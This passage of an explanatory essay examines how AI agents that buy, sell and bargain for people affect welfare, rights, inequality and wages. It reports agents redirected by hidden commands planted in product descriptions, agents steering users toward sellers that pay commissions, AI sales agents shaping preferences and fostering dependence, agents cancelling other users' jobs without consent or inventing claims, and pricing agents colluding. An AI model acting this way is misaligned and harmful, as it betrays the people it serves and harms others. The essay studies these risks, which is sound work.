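where the largest divergence ignores the sign and covers everything the principal could afford. Here the divergence is +10 for B and −10 for A, so the limit is 20. The factor of two appears because the delegate can overrate the plan it buys and also underrate the best one. If it overrated both plans by 10, it would still buy A and Ann would lose nothing.

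The limit depends on the assistant's worst error, not its typical one, which makes it less reassuring than it looks. Testing the assistant on fifty ordinary plans could show errors of 10 at most. But an insurer that learned how the assistant scores plans could design one worth 35 that it scores at 95. The largest divergence would then be 60, the limit would rise to 120, and Ann would lose 65. The calculation also requires the assistant's scores and Ann's welfare to be on a common scale, and there is no obvious way to do that.

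Delegation can run through several AI systems, as when an assistant hires a negotiating agent that hires another. Perrier shows that the last system's divergence is the sum of the changes at each link. These changes may cancel out, but if each of three links can shift a score by 5 in either direction, the final divergence can reach 15, and the principal can lose up to 30.

Perrier recommends liability, audits and disclosure of the model that scores the delegate's choices. All three depend on somebody noticing a bad purchase, and Ann may not discover that her insurance is inadequate until she falls ill. Catalini and colleagues call this delay feedback latency, and a long delay makes checking expensive.

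Delegation may still be worthwhile. Perrier's conditions are sufficient for efficiency, so when one fails, the proof no longer applies but the outcome may still be efficient. The right comparison for Ann is with the plan she would have chosen alone. The theorem assumes that people who choose for themselves choose perfectly, but hardly anyone understands an insurance contract well enough to do that. If she would have picked a plan worth 70, she is better off with the assistant, despite the loss of 19.

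### Customers whose preferences a firm has shaped

In Perrier's second example, a company sells an AI service and also runs technology that shapes its customers' attention and preferences. Suppose a companion app costs 5 a month and a new user values it at 3, so she would not buy it. During a free trial the app makes her dependent on it, after which she values it at 12 and subscribes. She gains 7 a month judged by her new preferences but loses 2 judged by her old ones. The sales records would look the same if she had instead learned to like a good product.

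Economists call this an externality, an effect on someone that no price takes into account. The usual remedy is to charge whoever causes it. If the shaping did harm worth 4 a month to each user, a charge of 4 would give the company a reason to stop, unless it earned more than that from the dependence. When the harm is pollution, a regulator can ask residents what clean air is worth to them, but here the company's shaping has altered the answer users would give. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average approval to conversations that could distort their judgment, which suggests that the problem is practical as well as philosophical.

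Friends, teachers and advertisers also change what people want, so a useful theory can't condemn all influence. In a June 2026 paper on the second welfare theorem, Perrier defines a manipulation externality more narrowly, as an effect one agent has on another by changing how their preferences are formed, when nobody has anticipated, priced, regulated or compensated for it. The effect matters to the theorem only if it changes which affordable bundles of goods the person would prefer to the one intended for them. Perrier exempts changes from public information or from a person's own "admissible" learning.

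Much depends on which preferences count as "admissible". Officials who decide which of a citizen's tastes are authentic gain a power that itself threatens autonomy, but if nobody decides, the company's account goes unchallenged. Regulating methods is probably safer than judging preferences. For example, a rule against designing a product to cause distress when users leave doesn't require anyone to determine what a particular user truly wants.

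### Fakes that pass for the real thing

Perrier's third example is about quality. Suppose an honest house inspection is worth 100 to a buyer and costs the inspector 70, while a report invented by an AI system costs almost nothing and is worth nothing. If buyers can't tell them apart and know that half are fake, they will pay at most 50. Honest inspectors can't cover their costs, so they leave, and buyers who know this stop paying for reports. The market then provides no honest inspections, though each would have created a gain of 30. Before buyers realise how many reports are fake, the outcome is arguably worse, because some freely pay 80 for a worthless one.

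The economist George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970, using the market for used cars. AI agents make the fakes cheaper and more convincing. The simple model leaves out some defences. Stiglitz notes that reputations and contracts matter as much as prices in real markets. An honest inspector could, for example, offer to pay for any defect the report missed. That promise separates honest inspectors from forgers only if the buyer can find the inspector later, which is a reason to want the kind of registry Arbel and colleagues propose.

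### Rights that money cannot replace

The second theorem relies on transfers to achieve whatever distribution a society wants. Perrier's June paper explains why this may not work for rights. Formally, a right is non-fungible if no quantity of goods would leave a person who lost it, but whose other rights stayed the same, exactly as well off as before.

A residential parking permit is fungible, meaning money can replace it, because a resident who loses it might be equally content with 300 a year instead. The right to refuse medical treatment may not be fungible. Suppose society wants Maria to have an income of 30,000 and the right to refuse treatment, but her health system relies on AI agents to decide who needs treatment, and no law recognises a refusal. If the government doubles her income to 60,000, she can rent a better flat, but she can't buy the power to refuse, because nobody sells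 it. If the right is non-fungible, even 6 million without it would not leave her as well off as 30,000 with it.

Perrier expresses this by giving each person two constraints. Maria can have goods x and rights a only if

p · x ≤ p · ω + T, and a is in ρ.

Under the first constraint, her goods, at prices p, may cost no more than what she owns, ω, plus her transfer, T. Under the second, her rights must be among those that institutions have assigned her, ρ. Raising T loosens only the first constraint, so somebody has to assign and enforce the right directly. Enforcement must also be fast enough, because a court order that arrives a month after the treatment protects Maria no better than a larger income would.

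It is unclear how many rights are non-fungible in this strict sense, and Perrier does not try to measure it. If Maria would be just as happy with 50 million in place of her right, the right has a price. People accept dangerous jobs for higher pay and give away personal data for free software, so fewer rights may qualify than most people would like to think. But a patient who accepts a particular operation is exercising the right to refuse, not selling it for good. Whether a right is non-fungible or just very expensive to replace may not matter much for policy. No government could pay every patient 50 million, so both kinds of right need direct protection.

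### Manipulation between the transfer and the purchase

Even a transfer that should work can fail if people's preferences change before they trade. In Perrier's three-stage account, the government announces its plan, then it makes the transfers, and then people trade. The government calculates the transfers from people's preferences at the first stage, but people trade on the preferences they have at the third.

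Suppose the government finds that a retired man named Tom would buy home care if he had an extra 10,000, so it pays him that amount. Over the next week, an AI sales agent talks to him every evening, learns that he is lonely, and persuades him that he would rather have a place in an investment club, which he buys. An economist looking only at the trades would see nothing wrong, because Tom used money he had received to buy what he now prefers at market prices. But the policy was meant to get him home care and it didn't, and sending him another 10,000 would expose him to the same agent again.

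If the agent had changed only Tom's taste in music, he would still have bought the care and the plan would have worked. Perrier also allows for changes the government anticipates. For other changes, the remedy is to protect recipients between payment and purchase, perhaps by barring sellers from targeting people who have just received a transfer. The government could instead provide the care directly, but letting recipients choose was a large part of the case for giving them money.

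Perrier's June paper has seven conditions of its own, some with no counterpart in ordinary economics. For instance, an AI system might rank options one way when a purchasing department consults it and another way when a legal department does, with no single set of preferences behind both. If such a system's welfare counts, institutions need a stable rule for deciding which ranking to use. They also need rules for systems that rewrite, copy or merge themselves.

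Perrier shows that these conditions are necessary for the standard proof, which relies on finding prices that separate the allocations people would prefer from those the economy can produce. Perrier does not rule out other ways of supporting the same allocation. The two theorems therefore show when economists can no longer use the usual argument that markets leave people better off, but not that markets with superhuman agents must fail or that people must lose from them.

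### Sen's conflict between rights and efficiency

Perrier builds on an older debate about whether rights and efficiency are compatible. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) started from the idea that if you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most of your neighbours prefer white. He turned this into a very weak requirement, that at least two people should each have the final say over at least one pair of options.

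Sen's example, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, involves two people called Lewd and Prude and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd do so. If Lewd has the final say on his own reading, "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". If Prude has the final say on his, "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so efficiency requires ranking it higher, which makes the ranking circular. Sen proved that no rule for ranking social outcomes can work for every possible set of preferences, avoid such circles, respect unanimous preferences and give two people even this much liberty.

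Perrier avoids the conflict through the model's assumptions. Each person's welfare depends only on their own goods and rights and on shared institutions, so nobody cares what anyone else reads. Protected rights also stay fixed in every comparison, which excludes any allocation in which everyone would gain by giving one up. "Efficient" then means the best that people can do without changing those rights. This seems a reasonable way to protect rights, but it leaves open the harder question of which rights to protect.

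Some of Sen's critics would exclude meddlesome preferences like Lewd's and Prude's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others argue his condition misdescribes rights. On one such view, a right includes the freedom to bargain it away, so Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd promised not to. That reply works only if each man can check that the other keeps his word.

The legal scholar Daniel Farber argues more broadly that the Pareto principle has no deep connection with freedom. A libertarian thinks people should get what they choose, while a follower of the Pareto principle thinks they should get what they would have chosen to advance their own welfare. If, for example, Ann's AI assistant predicted her wishes perfectly and made every decision for her, she would always get the bundle she liked best, and an analysis based on goods alone would show no loss. Perrier's version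 would show a loss only if the rights in her welfare function included the power to decide for herself.

People can also be treated well without being secure. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in his republican account of freedom, holds that people are unfree if they live at someone else's mercy, however kind that person is. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds that this kind of freedom conflicts with the Pareto principle in much the same way as Sen's does. Someone who depends entirely on the goodwill of an AI system, or of the company that runs it, could live in a perfectly efficient economy and still be unfree in Pettit's sense.

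### Efficient economies in which people own little

Autor's case of one person owning everything also applies to an AI economy. Suppose AI systems control 990 of 1,000 units of goods and people have the other 10. If only people's welfare counts, and the AI systems use their 990 units for purposes that benefit nobody, the allocation is inefficient, because moving a unit to a person would help that person and hurt no one whose welfare counts. If the AI systems' welfare counts too, the same transfer makes one of them worse off, so the allocation can be efficient.

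A decision about moral status could therefore turn a wasteful allocation into an efficient one without any goods changing hands. That is a reason not to treat efficiency as a sign that people are doing well, but it is not a good reason to deny that an AI system has welfare if it really does.

The number of recipients matters too, because AI systems can be copied. Suppose a government divides 200,000 equally among 1,000 people and 1,000 AI systems whose welfare counts, so each gets 100. If the AI systems then copy themselves until there are 9,000 of them, each recipient gets 20, and the people's share of the total falls from a half to a tenth. Perrier's June paper requires that copying either leave the target allocation unchanged, carry a price or be subject to rules, such as a cap on how many copies can claim a transfer.

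If people own too little, the classical answer is to redistribute. Stiglitz explains that governments already find this difficult because they don't know enough about individuals to set true lump-sum taxes. They instead tax things they can observe, such as income, and people change their behaviour to pay less. Lawyers have long helped rich clients do this, and AI agents could do it much faster. Under a 10 per cent tax on company wealth above 1 million, an AI-run company with 10 million would owe 900,000. If it split itself into ten companies with 1 million each before the assessment, they would owe nothing. The tax authority could treat linked companies as one, but only if it identified the links before the company reorganised again.

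A more basic problem is that the second theorem assumes the transfers are carried out. In its model, nobody who owes money can hide it, move it abroad or refuse to pay. The theorem shows that redistribution is compatible with efficiency, but not that a government could enforce it against agents that act faster than its tax inspectors. This favours settling who owns what early, while the government can still enforce redistribution.

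Stiglitz adds that who owns what can affect how much an economy produces. A sharecropper who gives the landlord a third or a half of the harvest has less reason to work hard than a farmer who owns the land. Giving tenants the land could raise output, although the landlords would lose. This argument for spreading ownership appeals even to people who care nothing about equality, but it weakens as production depends less on how hard people work.

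### Are these ordinary market failures?

Economists have studied bad delegates, side effects and hidden quality for decades, so it is fair to ask what AI adds. Stiglitz's own work strengthens this objection. He and Bruce Greenwald showed that when information is imperfect and people can't insure against every risk, a government with equally limited information could generally achieve a more efficient outcome than the market does.

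Stiglitz gives a deliberately odd example in which employers can't tell able workers from less able ones, so they pay everyone the same. If cheap alcohol kept more of the less able workers at home, the average quality of those who came to work would rise, and employers could gain more than an alcohol subsidy would cost. No single employer could bring this about, but a government could, even without knowing which workers were able. Since information is never perfect, Stiglitz concludes that inefficiency is everywhere and that confidence in the invisible hand is an article of faith. Vilks, in *The Late and Tragic Triumph of an Economic Myth*, goes further and treats what economic theorists had established by about 1970 as a refutation of the invisible hand. On this view, markets never guaranteed efficient outcomes, so AI agents can't take that guarantee away.

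Perrier accepts that the three failures are of familiar types but argues that AI changes how common and how large they are, and how they reach people. When delegates are cheap, companies can engineer preferences and AI systems produce claims faster than anyone can check them, assumptions that economists could once leave unstated become critical. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about quantities, which a theorem can't establish. AI could also reduce some of the oldest market failures. Perrier cites research suggesting that AI agents could make it cheaper to find out what people want, enforce contracts and verify identities.

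Manipulation is the strongest reason to treat AI as more than an increase in scale. A person cheated by a forged inspection report still wants a sound house and will be angry when they discover the fraud. Someone whose preferences an AI has changed may never complain, so the seller may not face the lawsuits, bad reviews and lost customers that normally discipline sellers. Advertising has always changed people's preferences to some extent, but an advertiser wrote one message for millions of people, while an AI agent can adjust its message to each person's replies.

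Autor sensibly suggests that anyone who wants to intervene in a market should diagnose why its outcome is not the best available, show how the remedy would fix that, and account for the distortions the remedy would cause. Perrier's conditions help with the diagnosis, since each one that fails points to a different repair. The size of the problem depends on how often delegates choose badly and how far AI systems can shift people's preferences, both of which experiments can measure.

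## How people fare when AI agents bargain for them or against them

The value of a better agent is easiest to see in a single sale. Suppose a laptop's owner won't sell for less than 60, and a buyer won't pay more than 100. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have a gain of 40 to divide. If each knows the other's limit and they bargain with equal skill, Nash's rule puts the price at 80. In practice, each side usually knows only its own limit, so much of bargaining is guessing the other's.

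### How a stronger agent moves the price

Suppose the seller can name one final price and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 120. A higher price brings in more money but is more likely to lose the sale. At a price p, the seller's expected gain is

(p − 60) × (120 − p) / 60,

where p − 60 is the gain from a sale and the rest is the chance of making one. This is largest at 90, so the buyer pays 90 and gains 10. Now suppose an AI agent studies the buyer's messages and past purchases and narrows the estimate to between 95 and 105. The best price is then 95, because asking for more would put a certain sale at risk for little extra money. An agent that can work out the limit exactly can charge 100.

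| Situation | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know both limits and bargain with equal skill | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Seller names the price, thinking the buyer's limit is 60 to 120 | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| Seller names the price, thinking the buyer's limit is 95 to 105 | 95 | 5 | 35 |
| Seller names the price, knowing the buyer's limit is 100 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Buyer names the price, knowing the seller's limit is 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

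Economists call it personalised pricing when a seller does this to every customer. In the example, a single price of 90 loses the half of customers whose limits are lower. Charging each customer their own limit is more efficient, since it doubles sales and raises the average total gain per customer from 22.5 to 30. But the buyers' part of that gain falls from 7.5 to zero, which leaves them no better off than if they had bought nothing.

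Rival sellers restrain this, because a buyer with an offer of 85 elsewhere won't pay 95. Finding rival offers takes time, which an agent can supply cheaply. If sellers' quotes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 100, and don't depend on one another, the lowest of n quotes averages

60 + 40 / (n + 1).

The lowest quote a buyer's agent finds is, on average, 80 if it collects one quote, 70 if it collects three and 62 if it collects nineteen. A seller's agent that collects bids from many buyers can push the price toward 100 in the same way.

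Patience also helps a bargainer when the two sides trade offers and lose something by delay, as in the standard model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. If each round of delay reduces both sides' gains by 5 per cent and the seller makes the first offer, the price is 80.5. If it reduces the buyer's gain by 20 per cent instead, the price is 93.3, because the buyer would rather concede now than wait. An AI agent doesn't get tired of haggling, but the person it works for may still need a laptop by Monday.

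A sales agent that guesses well, searches widely and waits patiently can at worst reduce the buyer's gain to nothing. Persuasion can do more damage because it changes the buyer's limit, as the companion app's free trial did. If the agent convinces the buyer that the laptop is worth 130 to them, they may pay 115, which is 15 above their original limit.

### Whether people with weaker agents lose, and whether they notice

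Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured the effect of having a better agent when trading real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one run, an all-Opus one, was binding. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

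People with Opus agents did better than people with Haiku agents. In the mixed runs, they completed about two more deals each. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The mean price was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the price. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

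The people who did worse mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a seven-point scale, with 4 as the fair middle, and gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also showed people their results from all four runs, without revealing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce.

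This may be partly because the volunteers were ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales, where getting something they wanted probably mattered more than a few dollars. But outside an experiment, people see only one outcome. The owner of the bike would have had $38 and no way of knowing about the $65. The volunteers were also colleagues in a friendly market, so the experiment gives little idea of how much a company's agent would take from a stranger.

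In a harder test without human participants, described in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conduct 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. Only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest never did. A simple program can prevent such losses by rejecting any deal below its owner's limit, but it is much harder to write one that recognises when its owner is getting a poor share of the gain.

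A stronger model didn't always get the larger share. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent of the gain, more than the 35.2 per cent that the weaker GPT-5-mini got. But when the companies' best models faced one another, Alibaba's capable Qwen model kept only 27 per cent as a seller. When models bargained against themselves, buyers averaged 40 per cent with OpenAI's models and 70 per cent with Qwen's. Someone choosing an agent by its general test scores could therefore choose badly. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) also points to large disparities between models in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), where buyer and seller agents haggled over real consumer products.

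How people instruct their agents has had mixed effects. Project Deal participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively did no better once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warmth was important to success, while dominance helped agents claim more value in the deals they reached. People writing instructions to win a competition probably get more out of them than the employees in Project Deal did in a ten-minute interview. *Agentic Interactions* calls the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and reports that it varies significantly from person to person.

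Money is also an incomplete measure of how well an agent did. One participant told Claude that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler, so an agent that got him the highest possible price would have failed him.

### Agentic inequality

Differences like these could give some people a lasting advantage. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) uses its title term for gaps in power, opportunity and outcomes that arise from unequal access to AI agents or from differences in the agents' abilities. It divides this inequality into three dimensions.

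Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. Cost, location and lack of technical knowledge can prevent it, and some people will refuse to use one on principle. Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and databases, and disposition. Disposition matters because an aggressive manner may help in a negotiation but hurt in customer service. Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once. In the laptop example, a buyer with one agent that can get three quotes before the offer expires pays 70 on average, and a buyer with enough agents to get nineteen quotes pays 62. The dimensions compound, because someone with many good agents can also have each one negotiate its quote down.

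Sharp and colleagues argue that this differs from older digital divides because agents act for people and compete directly with one another. A bargaining agent becomes less useful when the other side gets a better one, whereas a laptop works just as well after a neighbour buys a faster one. Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that this can lead to an arms race. They expect agents to replace some market prices with one-to-one negotiations, in which both sides may waste money on improving their position.

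Suppose a better agent costs 5 and moves the price of the laptop by 10 in favour of whoever uses it, provided the other side doesn't have one. If only the buyer pays for it, the price falls from 80 to 70, and the buyer gains 25 after the cost instead of 20. The seller then gains only 10, but can raise that to 15 by paying for the better agent too. If the seller does, the price returns to 80, so neither side has an advantage and each gains 15. The company that sells the agents receives the 10 they paid.

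Sharp and colleagues acknowledge reasons to expect a smaller gap. Returns to quality may diminish and running costs are falling, so cheap agents could be good enough for most purposes. They also think agents could reduce existing inequality, for instance by filling in forms and claiming benefits for people who now give up on the paperwork. An eighth of the price is trivial for a ping-pong ball but would matter for rent.

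### The case for cheap bargaining

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed argument that AI agents could strengthen ordinary people. It starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that the cost of using markets shapes how people and firms organise their dealings. These transaction costs include learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies, all of which AI agents may do very cheaply.

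Households have the most to gain from AI agents that bargain for them because they now bargain the least. Someone may buy a home once in ten years from a seller whose human agent negotiates sales every week. An AI agent that draws on millions of transactions could give the buyer similar experience. Phone companies profit when customers choose plans that don't fit their usage, and an agent that chose plans based on actual usage would end that profit. Agents can also negotiate with many parties at once and start well in advance. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that begins haggling in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027.

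Jobseekers could benefit as well. Shahidi and colleagues cite research in which algorithmic help with applications significantly increased hiring. They also suggest that agents could ask an employer about maternity leave under an agreed protocol, so that the question reveals nothing about the applicant's plans.

They don't claim that buyers will necessarily come out ahead. The internet largely failed to eliminate price differences between sellers, although many economists expected it to. Firms may hide their real prices better as agents get better at finding them. Personalised pricing may make markets more efficient without benefiting consumers, as in the laptop example. If everyone's agent applies for every job, employers get so many applications that it's harder to choose the right person.

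*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents shopped for restaurant meals and building work for up to 100 customers, and other agents represented up to 300 businesses. A purchase benefited the customer only if it met every requirement, and a lower price increased the benefit. When the market gave each shopping agent the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest total benefit possible. When agents had to search for themselves, most of the leading models still did better than a shopper who chose the cheapest matching menu without knowing about features such as parking.

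When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. They also chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

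This undermines the simplest argument that easier search helps buyers. A buyer who receives nineteen quotes for the laptop pays 62 on average only if the agent compares them and picks the lowest. If it takes the first, the buyer pays 80 on average, the same as if it had asked one seller. Businesses would then compete to reply quickly and have less reason to cut prices.

Easier bargaining also helps only if the other side honors the deal. Suppose the buyer's agent finds a laptop for 64 from an unknown seller, but it is faulty and worth only 40, so the buyer loses 24. If getting a refund would cost more than that, the seller can ignore the complaint. Buyers who expect this will go back to a familiar shop that charges 90 and lose the saving from search. Even if agents make contracts cheaper to enforce, as Shahidi and colleagues expect, someone must still have the power to make the seller pay.

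### Whose side the agent is on

The Coasean argument also assumes that the buyer's agent works for the buyer. Few people will build their own agents, so most will depend on a company with its own interests. Stocker and Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms, advertisers and others whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's. These parties can influence the agent through its training, its instructions or the information it receives, and the user may never find out.

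In the laptop example, the agent might have quotes of 64 and 70 and recommend the higher one because that seller pays the agent's provider a commission of 4. The buyer gains 30 instead of 36 and has no reason to complain, since 70 is still a good price. If the agent tells the seller that the buyer would pay 100, the buyer could lose the entire gain. Perrier's limit on the losses from an unfaithful delegate covers both these cases and honest mistakes, but in these cases someone profits from the agent's departure from the buyer's interests and has a reason to hide it.

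Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A user's own agent can compare platforms and is more likely to be loyal to the user. A platform's agent is easier to use and may work better on that platform, but it can steer people toward whatever the platform wants to sell. Platforms can also block outside agents. Shahidi and colleagues think many agents may be free and funded by advertising, as web search is. If so, people who can't pay could end up with agents that are as capable as anyone's but less loyal, and tests of ability would not detect this inequality.

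Outsiders can also manipulate an agent that is loyal to its user. Bansal and colleagues had businesses add fake awards, invented reviews, frightening claims about competitors and hidden commands to the descriptions that shopping agents read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but was somewhat vulnerable to the most forceful commands. GPT-4o and two small open models were more vulnerable, and hidden commands often redirected all their payments to the manipulator.

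These tests tried sales tactics on software, so they can't show how far an AI sales agent could move a human buyer's limit. But when people delegate their shopping to an AI agent, a seller only has to persuade the agent. Better models were more resistant to the tactics, which is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the tactics in advance. A capable sales agent could try thousands of variations and keep the ones that worked. Stocker and Lehr add that a good agent can do more harm if it betrays people, because they come to trust it and stop checking.

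### When everyone has their own agent

People may do badly as a group even when every agent is capable and loyal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found this in tests where simulated users had to share something. Its 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group bookings or food orders. The study compared a single agent that served everyone with a team in which each user had an agent, and tested up to five recent models. In every scenario, one person's request limited what others could have, though none involved haggling over a price.

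Teams did worse than the single agent in every setting. With the shared computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result as a single agent, 30 per cent as a team whose members could exchange messages, and 7 per cent as a team whose members couldn't. In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as teams did.

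The failures were often mundane. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders, somebody nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often acted before the message arrived. Agents overrode one another's choices in roughly two thirds to three quarters of these team runs, and more than half of the runs with Claude models included an invented claim about somebody.

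When agents shared a computing budget, OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had a higher total score, so a group could look better off because some agents interfered with other people's work.

Better rules closed much of the gap. In the clinic, firmer booking instructions raised the share of patients that Opus 5 teams scheduled from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3. On the computing budget, small teams outperformed the single agent when a lead agent was told to put the most valuable jobs first. Paliskara and colleagues caution that when people's agents meet by chance, nobody may be in a position to appoint a lead.

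A single agent has a political drawback that these scores don't include, because whoever sets its priorities decides whose request comes last. If one agent arranged the laptop sale for both sides, it would know both limits and could skip the haggling. A neutral agent might set the price at 80, but one owned by a shop could set it at 99, and the buyer would have no agent to object.

### Rules for markets with agents

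Hadfield and Koh ask what rules such markets would need. One concern is that people can choose their agents' preferences. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out long ago that a negotiator can gain by sending someone less eager to agree. A human representative with exactly the right stubbornness is hard to find, but people can set an AI agent's stubbornness directly. Hadfield and Koh warn that if both sides set it high, the result could be a race to the bottom that destroys the gain they are bargaining over. In the laptop example, ten rounds of delay, each losing 5 per cent, would leave about 24 of the original 40.

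Liang and Xu's results partly support this. Among the factors the experiment changed, the patience written into the agents' instructions explained 90 per cent of the variation in how they divided the gain. Agents bargained for nearly three rounds on average, against a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and the delay would have lost them 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gain. The size of that loss depends on the penalty the experiment set for delay. Real rounds between machines might take seconds, in which case extra rounds would do less harm.

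Agents might avoid the race by reading each other's code to confirm that both will cooperate. Hadfield and Koh note that people have no equivalent way to prove their intentions. But an agent's instructions may contain its owner's price limit, and revealing that would let the other side take the whole gain from the deal. A workable system would have to prove how an agent bargains without revealing the limit.

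Collusion between sellers' agents is a problem for buyers even if their own agents are excellent. In experiments, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high without being told to, and Hadfield and Koh cite evidence that the same thing happened at German petrol stations after 2017. Getting nineteen quotes for a laptop doesn't help a buyer if every seller's agent has settled on the same high price. A company that supplied agents to many sellers could profit by designing them to collude.

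A public record of broken promises gives agents a reason to keep their promises, but it is unclear whether one accidental breach should exclude an agent permanently, and an agent may be able to falsify its record. Mistakes by many independent shoppers tend to cancel out, whereas millions of copies of one model may all wrongly favour the same product, so that its price no longer reflects what people want. Hadfield and Koh suggest that some agents may need a licence, as lawyers do. They pose most of these issues as research questions, and the markets are emerging before those questions have been answered.

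### What these tests can show about superhuman agents

AI agents can already bargain better than people in narrow games. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) was an experiment in which 243 people bargained with the help of an AI adviser, coach or delegate. It used an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash that had outperformed people at the game. But a game fixes what each outcome is worth and which moves are allowed, so it can measure how well an agent divides a gain, but not what the agent would do if it could influence what people want or cut off their alternatives.

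Stronger models stopped accepting loss-making contracts and became harder to trick, so some weaknesses of today's agents may disappear, though strong and weak models alike preferred first offers. If both sides' agents improve together, the laptop still sells for about 80, but a person who bargains alone doesn't improve and so falls further behind with every new model.

If a laptop is worth 100 to a buyer, no agent, however capable, can get more than 100 for it as long as the buyer knows what it is worth to them, can check what they are getting and is free to walk away. A superhuman seller could charge the full 100, but would have to persuade, deceive or corner the buyer to get more. Paying the full 100 for a laptop is a modest loss, but the most a person would pay for housing or medicine may be nearly everything they have.

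## What happens to workers' leverage when AI can replace them

Most people depend on their wages to pay for housing and medicine. Work also gives them power beyond their pay. Employees can strike, quit, or refuse to do something they think is wrong, but how much doing so hurts their employer depends on how easily it can replace them.

### What a strike costs an employer

Suppose a firm's clerks each produce work worth 300 a day and earn 200. When a clerk strikes, the firm loses 300 of output and saves 200 in wages, so the strike costs it 100 a day. If an AI system can do the same work for 220 a day, the firm still makes 80, so the strike costs it only 20. If the AI costs 190, the firm makes more during the strike than before it and has no reason to take the clerk back, even though the clerk is as productive as ever.

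However, the AI system has to be ready. If installing it takes six months, a one-month strike still costs the firm 100 a day per clerk. A pilot project in the next office may be enough to weaken a strike, so workers can lose their leverage well before anyone loses a job.

One worker's refusal can sometimes stop a whole project. An engineer who won't approve an unsafe bridge can stop it only while the firm needs an engineer's approval. AI agents could also refuse, but whoever trains them would decide what they refuse.

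Partial automation can increase workers' leverage for a while. If AI does nine steps of a job and only a person can do the tenth, all the output depends on that person. Whether workers gain or lose from automation therefore depends on how much of the work still requires them.

### How the cost of AI caps the wage

Once AI can do a job as well as a person, an employer who cares only about results won't pay the person more than the AI costs. Suppose a reviewer handles 40 insurance claims a day and an AI system can review each one for $2. The employer will then pay the reviewer at most $80 a day. If the AI's cost falls to $0.50 a claim, that maximum falls to $20.

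AI errors raise the cap. If the AI makes one extra mistake in every 100 claims, and each mistake costs the insurer 100, the average cost per claim rises by 1, and the cap becomes 120 at the higher computing cost and 60 at the lower one. As computing gets cheaper, the reviewer's wage is protected mainly by the costs of mistakes and checking. Strict liability for AI errors therefore also protects wages by making the insurer pay for them.

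Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a theory of long-run wages on this cap. In his model, people whose work AI also does earn

wage = A × C,

where C is the computing power needed to replicate their work and A is the output that one more unit of computing power would produce elsewhere. Workers who can do several tasks choose the one that would take the most computing power to replicate. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because a computer that replaces a person can't do something else at the same time. People in jobs that AI could do but firms haven't automated earn less than the cap, since otherwise firms would automate those jobs too.

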